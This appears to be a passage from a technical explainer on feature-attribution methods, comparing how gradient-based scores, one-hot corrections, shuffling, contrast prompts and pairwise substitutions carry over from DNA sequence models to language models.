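Using gradients to choose which changes to measure transfers well, because the method does not require accurate estimates. A developer can measure the highest-ranked token swaps, plus a random sample of the rest to check whether the gradient is missing important ones.

The one-hot correction has a counterpart too. Averaging the estimated drop over all replacements in the vocabulary gives

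g · (x − x̄)

where x is the token's embedding and x̄ is the average of all the embeddings. Unlike gradient × input, this score does not change if a constant vector moves from the position embeddings to the word embeddings. However, any letter can replace any other in DNA, while most tokens would make nonsense of a given sentence. An average over a short list of plausible replacements would be a better summary of the edits a developer cares about.

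The correction is less useful for the gradient norm in text. In DNA, differences between letters cover only three of the four dimensions, so one direction of the gradient is always meaningless. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens usually has embeddings that differ in every direction of a space with a few thousand dimensions. The gradient can still point in a direction that leads to no token, but there is no single direction to subtract.

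Shuffling transfers poorly to language models because a shuffled prompt keeps the words but loses the grammar, and the model may respond mainly to the disorder. A contrast prompt, such as the one about Beijing, works better because it changes one fact and keeps the form of the text.

Single substitutions can mislead in both DNA and text. If a DNA sequence contains two copies of a binding site and either is enough, changing any one letter may have almost no measured effect. The same is true of removing one of two sufficient words from a text. Testing every pair of substitutions in a 200-letter DNA sequence takes 179,100 runs, which is feasible for a small model. A 200-token text has about 50 trillion pairs if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so a developer has to choose which words to change together. Integrated gradients can help with that choice.
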